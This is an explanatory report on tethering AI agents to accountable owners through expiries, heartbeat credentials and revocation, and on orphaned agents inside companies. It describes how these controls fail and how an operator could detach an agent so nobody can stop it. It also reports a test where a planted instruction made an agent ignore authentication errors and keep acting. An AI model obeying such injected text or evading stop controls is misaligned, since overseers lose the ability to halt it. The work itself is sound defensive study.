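# Tethering AI agents to owners: what it prevents when operators forget and when they refuse

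## What a tether is and how AI agents come to have no owner

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions through tools, accounts or websites over many steps. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design as a language model, like those behind chatbots, inside a simpler piece of software called scaffolding. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt, turns the reply into a command such as opening a page or running code, returns the result to the model and repeats the process. Open-source projects such as AutoGPT drew wide attention to this design in 2023. The loop continues until the agent reaches its goal or gets stuck, but an agent with an open-ended job, such as watching prices or answering messages, has no final step at which to stop.

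The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and is answerable for it. An ownerless agent is one still running with no person or organisation directing it, watching it or answering for it. Agents can become ownerless when their operators forget them, change jobs, die or go out of business, and a few operators release agents so that nobody will own them. A tether is any arrangement that stops an agent, or cuts off its access, unless an accountable owner keeps it authorised. This report tests the claim that tethers prevent operators from leaving agents running through neglect but do not stop people from releasing ownerless agents on purpose.

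### What an agent needs to keep running

An agent needs a model, a computer, credentials and money. A company may host the model and charge for each use, or the operator may download the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run them without a provider. The computer, often rented, runs the scaffolding. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that an email service, bank or website uses to recognise the agent's account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the running cost into five parts: calls to the model, outside tools, computing and storage, payment fees, and the waste from failed attempts.

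For an ordinary agent, a human sponsor supplies all of this. Qu and colleagues call ending such an agent trivial, since the sponsor can shut down the process or revoke the credentials. They contrast it with a self-sovereign agent, which pays its own running costs and can continue without a human sponsor.

The task is "trivial" only if somebody is there to do it. The four needs require no attention once the operator has set them up. A cloud company keeps charging a stored card, and an access token with no expiry date keeps working. The operating cost can also be small, and Qu and colleagues mention about one dollar an hour for one cheap model in some configurations. At that rate, 500 dollars pays for about three weeks of continuous running, or about eight years if the agent works ten minutes a day and the operator pays only for working time.

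Part of the agent's work can also continue after its process is shut down. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's task puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then cancels the task, revokes the token that started it and sees the local process exit, all of which suggest that the agent has stopped. But the queue has already accepted the message, and a remote worker can still pick it up and complete the reservation. Qu and colleagues' claim therefore holds for an agent that does all its work in its own process, but holds less well once the agent has handed work to other systems.

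### Expiry, heartbeat and revocation

Tethers come in three kinds. Under an **expiry**, permission ends at a set time unless the owner renews it. If each renewal lasts thirty days, an agent whose operator vanishes will stop within thirty days, and after fifteen on average if the operator vanishes at a random point in the term. A shorter term stops abandoned agents sooner but requires more renewals, so more agents will stop because their owner was on holiday and missed one.

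Under a **heartbeat**, the owner's side must send a signed signal at regular intervals, and the permission ends if the signal stops. Many trains work in a similar way, braking automatically if the driver stops pressing a pedal or button. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a credential protocol of this kind for AI agents, which requires periodic proof that an agent's parent is still live. A heartbeat differs from an expiry mostly in its shorter interval, which means that a machine will normally send the signal. That machine can keep sending it after the owner has forgotten the machine exists. Automatic renewal creates the same problem for an expiry. Either one protects against neglect only if, at some point in the chain, an accountable person has to act for the permission to be renewed.

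**Revocation** means deliberately withdrawing an agent's permission, as when a customer cancels a stolen bank card. If nobody acts, an expiry or a heartbeat stops the agent, but an agent that can only be stopped by revocation keeps running. That makes revocation a poor remedy for forgetting, at least where the person with the power to revoke is the one who forgot.

It also requires more of the verifier, the service that checks an agent's credentials before letting it act. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol document from the company ChainIT, explains that a valid signature and an unexpired date show that somebody issued the credential, that nobody has altered it and that its term is still running. They don't show whether it has since been revoked, just as the date printed on a stolen bank card doesn't show whether the bank has cancelled it. The verifier therefore also needs a live status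 check, or a signed status record that is recent enough to trust.

Zhu and Wang identify a limit that applies to all of these mechanisms. Revocation, short-lived or heartbeat-renewed credentials, and time-limited leases are effective when every use of the permission passes through its issuer, and when the mechanism also covers any further credentials the agent has created and any work other systems have already accepted. An agent that used its first key to obtain a second may keep running after the first is revoked or expires.

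An **identifier**, by contrast, is a label that tells others which agent they are dealing with and, in some designs, whose agent it is. It is like a licence plate, which lets the police trace a car's keeper but can't stop the car. An identifier can make revocation easier, because a person with a complaint knows where to send it, but an agent with a valid identifier will keep running even if it has no owner.

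### From a step limit to agent identifiers

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, argued in *The Atlantic* in July 2024 that society should bring AI agents under control before they became common. Zittrain explained the reasoning at more length in a podcast that October, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). Zittrain identifies three properties of agents: they work out their own means to a goal, they act outside the chat window, and their operators can start them and forget them. The third bears on tethers. Most paid services require regular payments, and Zittrain treats the subscription as a natural checkpoint because it keeps the customer in touch with the service and leaves a trail back to the customer. An agent can run without that checkpoint, since its operator could buy ten years of computing in advance, much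 as people reserve an internet domain for ten years, and then leave. In one of Zittrain's examples, a person with a grudge pays 500 dollars for a bot to harass somebody wherever they appear online, then forgets the grudge while the bot carries on.

Zittrain borrows his remedy from internet routing. Data crosses the internet in packets, which routers pass to one another, and a wrongly configured route could send a packet round in circles for ever. Each packet therefore carries a "time to live", a count of the hops it may still make, and a router discards any packet that arrives with no hops left. Similarly, an agent would pause after a certain number of steps until a human revived it. Different kinds of agent might get different allowances, and a label could show the allowance to others, who would be somewhat suspicious of an agent allowed a million steps.

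This expiry counts steps, while most count days. A limit of 10,000 steps would halt a busy agent quickly but let an agent that takes ten steps a day run for almost three years. The agents people forget may well be the ones that take few steps, so a limit in calendar time looks like a better fit for them.

Zittrain also wanted something like licence plates for agents, which would hide the owner's identity from the public but not from the authorities. To encourage labelling, the law would cap liability for those who label their agents. A pizza shop would have good reason to hesitate over an order for a thousand pizzas from an unlabelled agent.

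Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and a changing group of co-authors worked out how agents could be labelled. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., January 2024) examines three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers attached to their outputs, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Its aim is to gather information about agents, and it mentions a tether only in passing, noting that records of how long an agent has been running could inform a decision to limit the lifetimes of certain agents. The paper acknowledges that a user could start another agent for the same purpose, with the same inputs and memory. A lifetime limit therefore achieves little unless somebody can recognise the successor.

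Later that year, in *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which roughly means each separate conversation or running agent. The ID would hold a unique string and information such as the agent's past incidents or the name of the deployer, the company that runs the system for its users. One of their scenarios, which they credit to Zittrain, is close to the forgotten agent. A user's agent makes recommendations across many services, then malfunctions and spams discussion forums without the user's knowledge. Each service could revoke the access token it had issued, but the agent could still move on to new services. With an ID, the services can all report the same agent to the deployer, who investigates and may shut it down. Chan and colleagues offer this as a backup for users who are careless or have many agents running in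 the background, and they concede that a deployer might not respond.

They recommended only limited experiments in high-stakes settings such as financial transactions, perhaps with lower rate limits for agents that show no ID, and held that services should still admit those agents. This was reasonable for an untried system with real drawbacks for privacy, but an operator who preferred not to have an ID would have lost little more than some speed.

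In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) widened the proposal to a set of shared systems outside the agent, more like traffic lights than driving lessons. Three of these concern attribution. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Certification lets third parties make, verify and revoke claims about an agent, such as how much autonomy it is allowed. Agent IDs give both kinds of information to anyone dealing with the agent. Other parts of the plan would let people intervene in an agent's actions, report incidents and undo mistakes.

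Identity binding supplies the accountable owner that a tether needs, and revocable certificates supply a means of withdrawal. Unlike Zittrain's proposal, however, Chan's do not make the agent stop by default when nobody acts. The two lines of work have since moved closer together. In March 2026 Zittrain co-organised a closed workshop at Harvard, the Berkman Klein Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026). Its agenda included both licence plates and how closely agents should be tethered to their human creators.

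The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described digital identities and permission systems for agents as too new for anyone to judge whether they would work at scale. Some of the underlying technology is already in common use, though. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* notes that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, is developing an authorisation framework based on OAuth. In OAuth, which is widely used, services issue access tokens that can have an expiry date and that the issuer can withdraw early.

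### How agents lose their owners

The operators of some ownerless agents have forgotten about them. These operators are alive and traceable, and would probably switch the agents off if reminded.

In other cases the operator is gone. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents that run on blockchains, lists an owner's death, the loss of the keys that control the agent, and the slow dissolution of a group that owned it. It observes that the usual tools for governing agents, from identifiers to liability, are designed for an owner who still exists, keeps watch and can be found. Reminders are useless in these cases, and so is revocation unless somebody else has the power to revoke. Forgotten agents and agents whose operators are gone both count as negligent abandonment, because nobody meant them to run on alone. The term covers death and bankruptcy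 even where nobody was at fault.

The remaining human cause is deliberate detachment, in which an operator releases an agent so that nobody owns it or can stop it. An agent may also escape its operator's control by its own actions, which is a separate problem with its own literature.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) lists an owner's death and deliberately obscured control as two situations in which an agent has no identifiable human sponsor. The two are much alike for a court looking for somebody to hold responsible, but they are very different for tethering, because an owner who has died had no reason to refuse a tether while alive, whereas someone hiding their control does.

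Whether an operator counts as forgetting or refusing depends mainly on whether they would have accepted a tether at the start, and less on how their attention later lapsed. The two can be hard to tell apart. Zittrain's harasser launched the bot on purpose and then forgot it, which sounds like neglect, but someone who wants a bot to pursue an enemy is unlikely to have agreed to a device that might stop it. Two operators might each pay for ten years of computing, one for convenience and the other to make the agent hard to stop, and the arrangements would look identical from outside.

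### Installation and outside checking

The packet counter that inspired Zittrain works for two reasons. The sender's operating system sets the count automatically, so nobody has to remember to do it. And the routers, which do not belong to the sender, do the counting and discard the packet when the count runs out.

Any tether for agents works only if somebody installs it and somebody outside the agent checks it. The operator could install it, the maker of the scaffolding could include it by default, or a deployer could impose it on every customer. The outside check is necessary because the operator, or an agent able to edit its own code, could remove a timer that exists only in the agent's own program. The company that hosts the model, a payment firm or a website might do the checking.

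Both conditions limit Chan's proposals. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in the infrastructure paper that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. No intermediary can monitor an agent that a user runs locally, and the earlier paper on IDs leaves open how people who run their own agents would get an ID. *Visibility into AI Agents* adds that a malicious actor could choose to run an agent locally to avoid detection.

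In negligent abandonment, the operator would have accepted a tether, so the main requirement is to install it by default before the neglect begins. In deliberate detachment, the operator will not install a tether unless outsiders require it. If a service that many agents need acts as a chokepoint by refusing those without a tether, an operator who wants that service has to install one. The refusal has no effect on an agent that can do without the service. The test for each case that follows is who would have installed the tether and who outside the agent would have checked it.

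## Heartbeat credentials: a tether that works by silence

Revocation requires a live status check, which slows each transaction and fails when the issuer can't be reached. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation when the issuer is unreachable as "extremely hard or even impossible", and considers five-minute tokens that the agent must keep refreshing.

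*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes another solution. The service still does its own checking, but it looks for a recent signal from the agent's parent, which is a program, often itself an agent, that starts other agents and gives them parts of a job. The parent stops an agent by no longer sending the signal. Without this check, child agents can keep using their tokens for minutes or hours after an operator shuts down their parent. Deochake calls these zombie agents, and the protocol is meant to put a short, predictable limit on how long they last.

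### How the check works

The parent signs with a private key that only it can use, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The protocol divides time into numbered slots of equal length. In each slot, the parent signs a short message made from its public key and the slot number. This signed message, called the heartbeat, is about 168 bytes, and one heartbeat serves all the parent's children.

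Each child has a key pair of its own and a credential. The credential contains a digital fingerprint computed from the parent's public key and the child's identifier, which ties the child to that one parent. When the child wants to use a service, the verifier sends it a challenge, and the child signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat. The verifier then makes four checks:

1. By the verifier's own clock, the heartbeat's slot number is recent enough.
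2. The signature on the heartbeat matches the parent's public key, which the verifier has stored.
3. The fingerprint in the credential matches this parent and this child.
4. The child's own signature is valid and covers the challenge.

If any check fails, the verifier refuses the request. The verifier needs only the stored public key and a clock, so it can run the checks without reaching the parent or any central server. The child can't produce a heartbeat because it never has the parent's private key, and it can't reuse old ones because the slot number shows their age.

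*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* points out that revoking an agent while one of its descendants is offline may not revoke a permission the descendant has saved for later. Deochake's protocol solves this problem because the saved permission goes stale by itself. If the parent does nothing, its children lose their access. The parent can also broadcast an explicit stop message, or stop one child by leaving it out when it distributes heartbeats.

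### The 40-second bound

Deochake proves that an agent can keep its access for at most *W* + *h* + *e* after its parent stops, where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat the verifier accepts (the freshness window), *h* is the length of a slot, and *e* is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the verifier's.

The recommended setting has a ten-second slot and a 30-second window. Suppose the parent stops during slot 10. The verifier accepts heartbeats up to three slots old, so it accepts the one from slot 10 through the end of slot 13 and refuses it from the start of slot 14. The agents therefore have between 30 and 40 seconds left, depending on how early in slot 10 the parent stopped. If the verifier's clock is one second behind, slot 14 starts a second late and the maximum becomes 41 seconds.

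A one-hour OAuth access token, by comparison, can outlast the decision to stop an agent by up to 3,600 seconds. Dividing 3,600 by 40 gives the 90-fold reduction that Deochake reports. The figure depends a good deal on the comparison, as the paper's own numbers show:

| Mechanism | Longest delay, network working | Longest delay, network cut |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour OAuth token | 3,600 seconds | 3,600 seconds |
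| Published list of withdrawn credentials | 3,600 seconds | over 3,600 seconds |
| Five-minute certificate | 300 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Heartbeat, ten-second slots | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |

Against the five-minute certificate, the improvement is seven and a half times.

The protocol depends on clocks instead of the network. A verifier whose clock is 30 seconds slow could accept a dead parent's heartbeat for 70 seconds. If the clock is 30 seconds fast, the verifier could refuse agents as soon as their parent stops, and could also refuse some healthy agents. If a clock is slow by more than the freshness window, the guarantee fails. Deochake considers this a good trade-off because clock drift is gradual and measurable. An uncorrected quartz clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, and ordinary network time services keep the error below a tenth of a second.

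For a forgotten agent, whether the renewals ever stop matters far more than whether the limit is 40 seconds or an hour. The shorter limit is useful to an operator who has seen an agent misbehave and wants it to stop immediately.

### What the tests found

Deochake ran the benchmarks on a single Apple M2 computer, first with the protocol alone and then with agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents worked in a sandbox, where they read and wrote files, reviewed code, queried databases and ran shell commands.

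With the protocol alone, agents kept access for at most 39.2 seconds after a parent stopped, against a bound of 40. With two-second slots, the maximum was 7.8 seconds against a bound of 8. In one stress test, a grandchild agent kept access for 8.16 seconds against a bound of 8. Deochake counts this as a pass, and the excess is presumably clock or measurement error, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's statement that every configuration stayed within the bound.

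The most informative test with real agents had five workers making continuous tool calls when the experimenter killed their orchestrator. With one-hour tokens, the workers made another 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds measured, and their tokens had most of an hour left. With heartbeats set to cut them off within 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the protocol did not slow the agents before it cut them off. At that rate, an hour-long token would allow about 14,000 calls after the shutdown. The recommended heartbeat setting would allow up to about 160, which could still do a lot of harm.

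In another test, a planted instruction told a worker to ignore authentication errors and continue. With only guardrails in the agent's own software, the worker completed 20 calls after revocation. With heartbeats, the model still obeyed the instruction, but the verifier refused all ten attempts it made after the window had closed, the only attempts counted. This test is the paper's clearest evidence for putting the check outside the agent, where nothing the model reads can switch it off.

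The largest test with real agents used 49 of them in a four-level hierarchy, with one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the experimenter killed the root, the other 48 all lost access within the 20-second bound, the slowest after 16.0 seconds.

The protocol added little delay. Five coding tasks took 19,700 milliseconds in total with heartbeats and 19,561 without, an overhead of 0.71%. That 139-millisecond difference could easily be chance, because a single call to the model takes anywhere from 1.3 to 8.9 seconds. The direct measurement, about 6.5 milliseconds per tool call, is more trustworthy and also small. Delay is therefore unlikely to be a serious objection, although Deochake has not tried the protocol on real networks that span several regions.

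### Work that is already under way

A heartbeat check can refuse an agent's next request but can't recall one that the verifier has already let through, such as the queued reservation in the earlier example from Zhu and Wang.

Zhu and Wang tested this in a local simulation of 17 cases. In the central comparison, a worker process had already scheduled an action when the controller tried to stop it. In two cases the worker acknowledged the controller's cancellation, but the action still took effect. It also took effect in a third case, where the controller retired the authority at its source. The action was stopped only in the two cases where the component that would carry it out had also put up a barrier against the retired authority. A heartbeat check could act as that barrier if the service repeated it at the moment of action, but it might then also refuse legitimate jobs that had waited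 in a queue for more than 40 seconds with an old heartbeat attached.

The stop controls that come with agent software do not reliably stop an agent's actions. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. In all six, some actions could still take effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled. Such limits are often documented. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, reviewed the documentation and found that A2A, a protocol through which agents delegate tasks to one another, guarantees only an attempt at cancellation, and that the Model Context Protocol lets the recipient of a cancellation ignore it.

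An agent's mistakes can also persist in agents that are not its children. Zhan and colleagues ran a smart-home service in which a planning agent issued a faulty schedule and a separate assistant read it. When they blocked the schedule at its source 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, the assistant still sent 13 wrong commands to a lamp in each run, as many as with no intervention. When a parent agent dies, a heartbeat stops its descendants, but an agent with a different parent can keep acting on what it has already read.

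Stopping an agent by withholding its heartbeat has one clear advantage over sending a revocation message, which can get lost and leave the agent running. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent a revocation to two receivers, each responsible for passing it on to four gateways that guarded files and a database. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the message, but the experimenters had cut one of them off from its gateways. Those four gateways admitted all 112 calls that reached them, out of 225 in the round, even though the sender's records showed a successful delivery. The proportion reflects how the experimenters divided up the calls, not how often such faults occur. As Liu and colleagues note, no protocol of this kind can get new information to an unreachable gateway. Under a heartbeat, the gateway needs no new information to stop the agent. However,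 a lost heartbeat stops an agent that should have kept running.

### Who controls the key

In Deochake's threat table, the outcome depends on who controls the parent's private key. If an agent misbehaves while its legitimate operator holds the key and can shut the parent down, the bound holds whether or not the agent cooperates. If a thief copies a child's key and its latest heartbeat, the thief can act alongside the real child but loses access when the child does. In a test of this case, both lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation.

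The guarantee fails if someone else obtains the parent's private key. The new holder can sign fresh heartbeats after the real operator has stopped, and verifiers will accept them until they replace their stored public key. The bound therefore depends on the parent keeping its key in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can sign with a key without revealing it.

In all of these cases, a legitimate operator wants the agents to stop when told. The protocol enforces the key holder's decision to stop, so it cannot restrain an operator who wants the agent to run without an owner. This operator holds the key legitimately, so there is no theft for an enclave to prevent. They can leave the parent signing on a server and walk away, and the verifier cannot distinguish its heartbeats from those of a well-run business. Or they can confine the agent to services that never ask for a heartbeat,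 where it doesn't matter whether the parent is alive. Neither option requires breaking the cryptography.

A service that requires heartbeats can delete such an operator's parent key from its store, which locks every agent that relies on that public key out of the service. But this is revocation, and it depends on somebody noticing the trouble and reporting it to the right place. The heartbeat does little to help with reporting, because none of the four checks establishes who owns the parent. The service would need something like the identity binding that Chan and colleagues proposed.

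### A running process and an attentive owner

A forgetful operator has no wish to evade the protocol, but whether it helps depends on what happens to the parent when the operator stops paying attention.

A valid heartbeat proves that something with access to the parent's private key was running within roughly the last 40 seconds. In Deochake's design, the orchestrator signs heartbeats in an automatic loop, so nobody has to remember to send them. If the parent runs on a laptop, its agents will lose access soon after the owner shuts the lid for good, but if it runs on a rented server that charges a stored card, they can continue as long as the card works.

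The shutdown tests all begin with somebody deliberately stopping the parent. Deochake states that the bound covers only the time after that, and that total exposure also includes the time the operator takes to notice a problem and act. For a forgotten agent, this first period has no limit. If an operator forgets about a group of agents in January and somebody cancels the server in September, the agents will have run unattended for eight months, and the protocol limits only how long they run after the cancellation, to at most 40 seconds.

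A missing heartbeat also can't stop the root agent at the top of a hierarchy, because the root has no parent to send heartbeats. The root in the 49-agent test was itself an agent, so an operator who forgets it leaves all 49 running. A hobbyist's single agent has no parent either, unless the hobbyist sets up a separate process to act as one.

Railways have also had signals that continued after the person responsible for them stopped paying attention. In January 2003, a train driver near Waterfall, in New South Wales, lost consciousness after a heart attack. The train had a pedal that was supposed to apply the brakes if the driver let go, but the weight of his legs was apparently enough to hold it down. The train derailed at speed and seven people died. The system common on German railways requires the driver to release the pedal briefly every 30 seconds and press it again, which an unconscious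 driver cannot do. An automatic signing loop is more like the Waterfall pedal, because it can keep sending the signal when the owner is no longer paying attention.

Other work on agents distinguishes a live signal from a healthy sender. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), heartbeats travel in the opposite direction, from the agent to a monitoring server. If the server receives none for two and a half intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable and notifies whoever is watching. The specification has a separate section on agents that keep reporting after they have hung or an attacker has taken them over.

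A tether involves a person only if it includes a step that software can't perform on the owner's behalf. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) requires a human to read a plain-language description of what the agent may do and sign it with a passkey, the kind of credential people use to log in with a phone. The signed mandate has an expiry date. Routine requests need nothing more, but for actions on a special list, the person must also approve a summary of the exact action, and that approval covers no other action. A forgotten agent would stop when its mandate expired, even if the owner's server kept running.

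Requiring a human signature catches absent owners much better than inattentive ones, because it proves only that a person responded. An owner who has left or died cannot renew a mandate, and one who ignores the request will lose the agent, but an owner may also renew a mandate without looking at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of requests from an agent stop paying close attention to what they approve.

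### The cost of failing closed

Heartbeat credentials have to fail closed, which means refusing access when in doubt, because a verifier can't distinguish a parent that has stopped from one whose signals aren't getting through. On the recommended setting, even a healthy group of agents freezes if no heartbeat gets through for 40 seconds, which Deochake calls unacceptable for mission-critical work.

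Occasional lost heartbeats cause few wrongful refusals. In a simulation of 100 agents, losing one heartbeat in ten at random caused verifiers to refuse only 0.15% of legitimate requests, because an agent has to miss four heartbeats in a row before its requests are refused. With three in ten lost, verifiers refused 1.24%. An outage is worse because it stops all the heartbeats at once.

Deochake offers three mitigations. The parent can sign enough heartbeats in advance to cover a planned disconnection. It can send each heartbeat by two routes, which cut wrongful refusals from 0.15% to 0.01% in the simulation with one heartbeat in ten lost. Or the verifier can allow a grace period, but this adds directly to the worst-case bound, so six extra slots would raise it from 40 seconds to 100. Signing in advance also weakens the tether, because if a parent hands out a day's signed heartbeats and then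 disappears, its agents won't detect this until the day is over. Deochake recommends keeping the supply to a small multiple of the freshness window.

These measures deal with missing messages but do little when the owner is absent. Suppose an owner spends three weeks in hospital. If a server sends the heartbeats, the agent keeps running with nobody watching it. If the owner has to renew the credential by hand each week, the agent stops, even if it was paying the rent or controlling the heating in a greenhouse. A credential renewed by a person therefore needs to last for weeks, while one renewed by a machine can last for seconds.

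An agent might need both a mandate that its owner signs every month and a heartbeat from the owner's server every ten seconds. The owner could then stop the agent in under a minute, and if the owner disappeared, the agent would run for a month at most. This would add one request a month for each agent and cause some wrongful stops when owners are ill or travelling. A deputy with the power to renew could reduce those stops.

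Deochake holds that refusing access is the right default when a rogue agent could do irreversible harm. This is persuasive for an agent with access to a company's production database, but less so for the greenhouse, where stopping the agent does the damage. Operators who depend on an agent every day will want long terms and grace periods, and if they later lose interest in it, it will keep running without them for as long as those settings allow.

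## Forgotten agents inside companies

An employee builds an agent, changes jobs and leaves it running, and nobody at the company remembers it is there. A tether should handle this kind of abandonment best, because forgetting is the only obstacle to shutting the agent down. The employee never meant the agent to keep running without an owner and would hardly have objected to an expiry date. The company still exists, remains answerable for what the agent does, and employs administrators who can switch it off. It also controls its directory, the central record of accounts and permissions, so it can both install the tether and do the checking.

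### An agent that outlasts its builder

Simform, a software consultancy, gives a hypothetical example set in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. In March a finance manager builds an agent that reconciles accounts. Copilot Studio creates an identity for the agent in the company's directory, Microsoft Entra, and she becomes the agent's sponsor, the person accountable for it. In June her department head leaves, and her manager field in the directory stays blank. In September she resigns, and the company disables her account. The agent keeps running because it has its own identity. Its record still lists her as sponsor, and Entra does not automatically check whether a sponsor's account is still active.

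Whether offboarding stops an agent depends on whose credentials the agent uses. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse*, a report from a company that sells agent security, sorts workplace agents into three types:

- Local agents, such as coding assistants, run on an employee's computer with that employee's own access. Disabling the account and collecting the laptop should stop most of what they do.
- Agentic chatbots are assistants that staff build on a platform such as ChatGPT or Copilot and connect to company systems. About half of those connections (51%) use a fixed key stored in the chatbot's settings, which can keep working after the person who put it there has gone.
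- Production agents run in the cloud under their own identities and respond to schedules or incoming messages, with no human prompt.

The finance manager's agent behaves like a production agent, even though a non-programmer built it. Of the agents Token Security found at its customers, 68.6% were local, the type that ordinary offboarding handles best.

### How common orphaned agents are

The most widely quoted figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. In the past year, 82% had discovered agents they had not known about, 41% more than once. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, meaning shutting them down and removing their access. Companies seem to take more care when starting agents than when shutting them down. Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility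 Issue* (2026) adds that about a fifth were confident that they do decommission agents, while 59% clearly document what their agents are for and 68% review permissions.

Token Security, which sells software that finds unknown agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Respondents reported having *discovered* unknown agents during the year, but the press release's headline says that 82% of enterprises *have* them. A company that found one stray agent in spring and registered it the same week did discover an unknown agent, but may no longer have one. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, warns that the survey is rough and vendor-run, but then describes the agents as ones "nobody had approved", which differs from both the headline and what respondents reported.

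An agent unknown to the security team may still have an attentive owner, such as an analyst who built it last month and uses it every day, so the 82% figure does not measure the share of agents without owners. The 21% figure is more relevant to tethers, because a company with no process for retiring agents relies on somebody remembering to retire them.

Token Security also has data from its customers' systems, which doesn't rely on respondents' beliefs. In those systems, 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used since their creation but still had active access. The report doesn't give the number of customers or chatbots, or the chatbots' ages, so some may have been only a week old. Companies that buy agent security also may not be typical.

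Unlike a running agent, an unused chatbot doesn't use its credentials until somebody types a prompt. The risk is that somebody else finds it and uses its access, since 28.8% of agentic chatbots were open to the whole organisation. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, compares these chatbots to forgotten service accounts (logins that belong to software). Apelblat thinks the chatbots are in some ways worse, because whoever creates one decides its access implicitly, outside the company's normal access reviews.

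Other surveys point the same way without settling the number:

- A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 professionals, also from January 2026, found that responsibility for agents' access was fragmented, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026).
- In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, 47% of security chiefs were confident that they could identify all their agents. Okta sells identity software. In the 418-person survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, which is a looser claim.
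- A SANS Institute survey, which SC Media's *Survey* reports, found that 92% of firms do not replace machine credentials every 90 days. A key that somebody stored in an agent's settings in March would probably still work in September.

Together, these figures make it likely that most large companies have a few orphaned agents. But none of them is a count of such agents, so a typical company could have five or five hundred.

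### Named sponsors and automatic transfer

Microsoft now sells many of the tools for keeping an agent attached to a person. Its Entra Agent ID distinguishes owners, who handle the technical side, from sponsors, who answer for the agent's purpose and decide whether to keep it. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for every agent identity. According to Simform, every new Copilot Studio agent has needed such an identity since July 2026, and companies cannot opt out. This meets the first condition for a tether, because a forgetful employee doesn't have to install anything.

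Microsoft's documents differ on what happens when the sponsor leaves. *Manage agent identities in your organization* states that Entra automatically reassigns the agent to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's instructions for administrators, however, describe the transfer as a task that administrators add to a workflow for employees who move or leave. Simform considers the instructions more accurate and finds that the task needs a manager's name in the departing employee's record, with no documented fallback if the field is blank. This gap would leave the finance manager's agent without a new sponsor.

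Even a successful transfer may achieve little. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that, without the workflows, sponsorship passes to the manager and nobody receives an alert. The agent keeps its permissions, and the manager does not know they are now its sponsor. The record names a current employee instead of a former one, but the agent is just as unattended. The workflows can email the manager and any co-sponsors, which at least gives somebody a reason to check on the agent.

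Administrators can also search for agents that have already lost their owners. Microsoft introduced a "Missing an Owner" view in the Microsoft 365 admin centre in August and September 2025, as it announced in *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls*. Administrators can block these agents, delete some of them, or reassign them to managers in bulk. Reassignment only works for agents built with Microsoft's Agent Builder or Copilot Studio.

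Which agents a search finds depends on what counts as ownerless. *Control 3.6*, part of a governance framework for Microsoft agents, notes that Microsoft uses the word for an agent identity with no assigned owner. The framework's own term, "orphaned", also covers agents whose owner, sponsor or maker has left, and agents whose software environment has been deleted. The finance manager's agent has a name in the sponsor field, so a search for blank fields could miss it, but a search for disabled accounts would find it.

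Companies can also retire an agent only partly. Rencore, a governance software vendor, has a check for agents whose user account is disabled but whose identity is still enabled. Such an agent has lost its mailbox and its presence in Teams, but it can still obtain access tokens and act. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says more generally that revoking an agent's current credentials is not enough to decommission it.

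*Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a registry of agents, a named owner for each, and five recorded stages from development to decommissioning. It also recommends reviewing all agents every quarter and automatically removing a retired agent's resources and permissions. Otherwise, AWS warns, a company ends up with "a graveyard of undocumented services with forgotten owners". But the customer has to set all this up, and the agents keep running if nobody holds the quarterly review. They would stop if each had an expiry date that only a review could extend.

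Short-lived credentials do not necessarily tether an agent to an owner. Artis's *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (2026) describes a broker that issues each agent a token for one task. The token lasts five minutes by default, and the agent can renew it up to a fixed limit. This defends well against stolen credentials, and the limit stops a single task from running for ever. But if a schedule starts the reconciliation every night, the agent will request a new token each time. The broker checks whether the application may have that access, but the design doesn't require it to check whether the finance manager still works there.

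### Why expiry catches what offboarding misses

Offboarding begins when a company records that somebody is leaving. But the finance manager may stay while the company buys new accounting software and no longer needs the reconciliation, or nothing may change except that she stops thinking about the agent. Human resources receives no departure notice in either case. Microsoft's workflows can also respond to a change of role, but a cancelled project may leave everyone in the same job, and forgetting about an agent creates no record.

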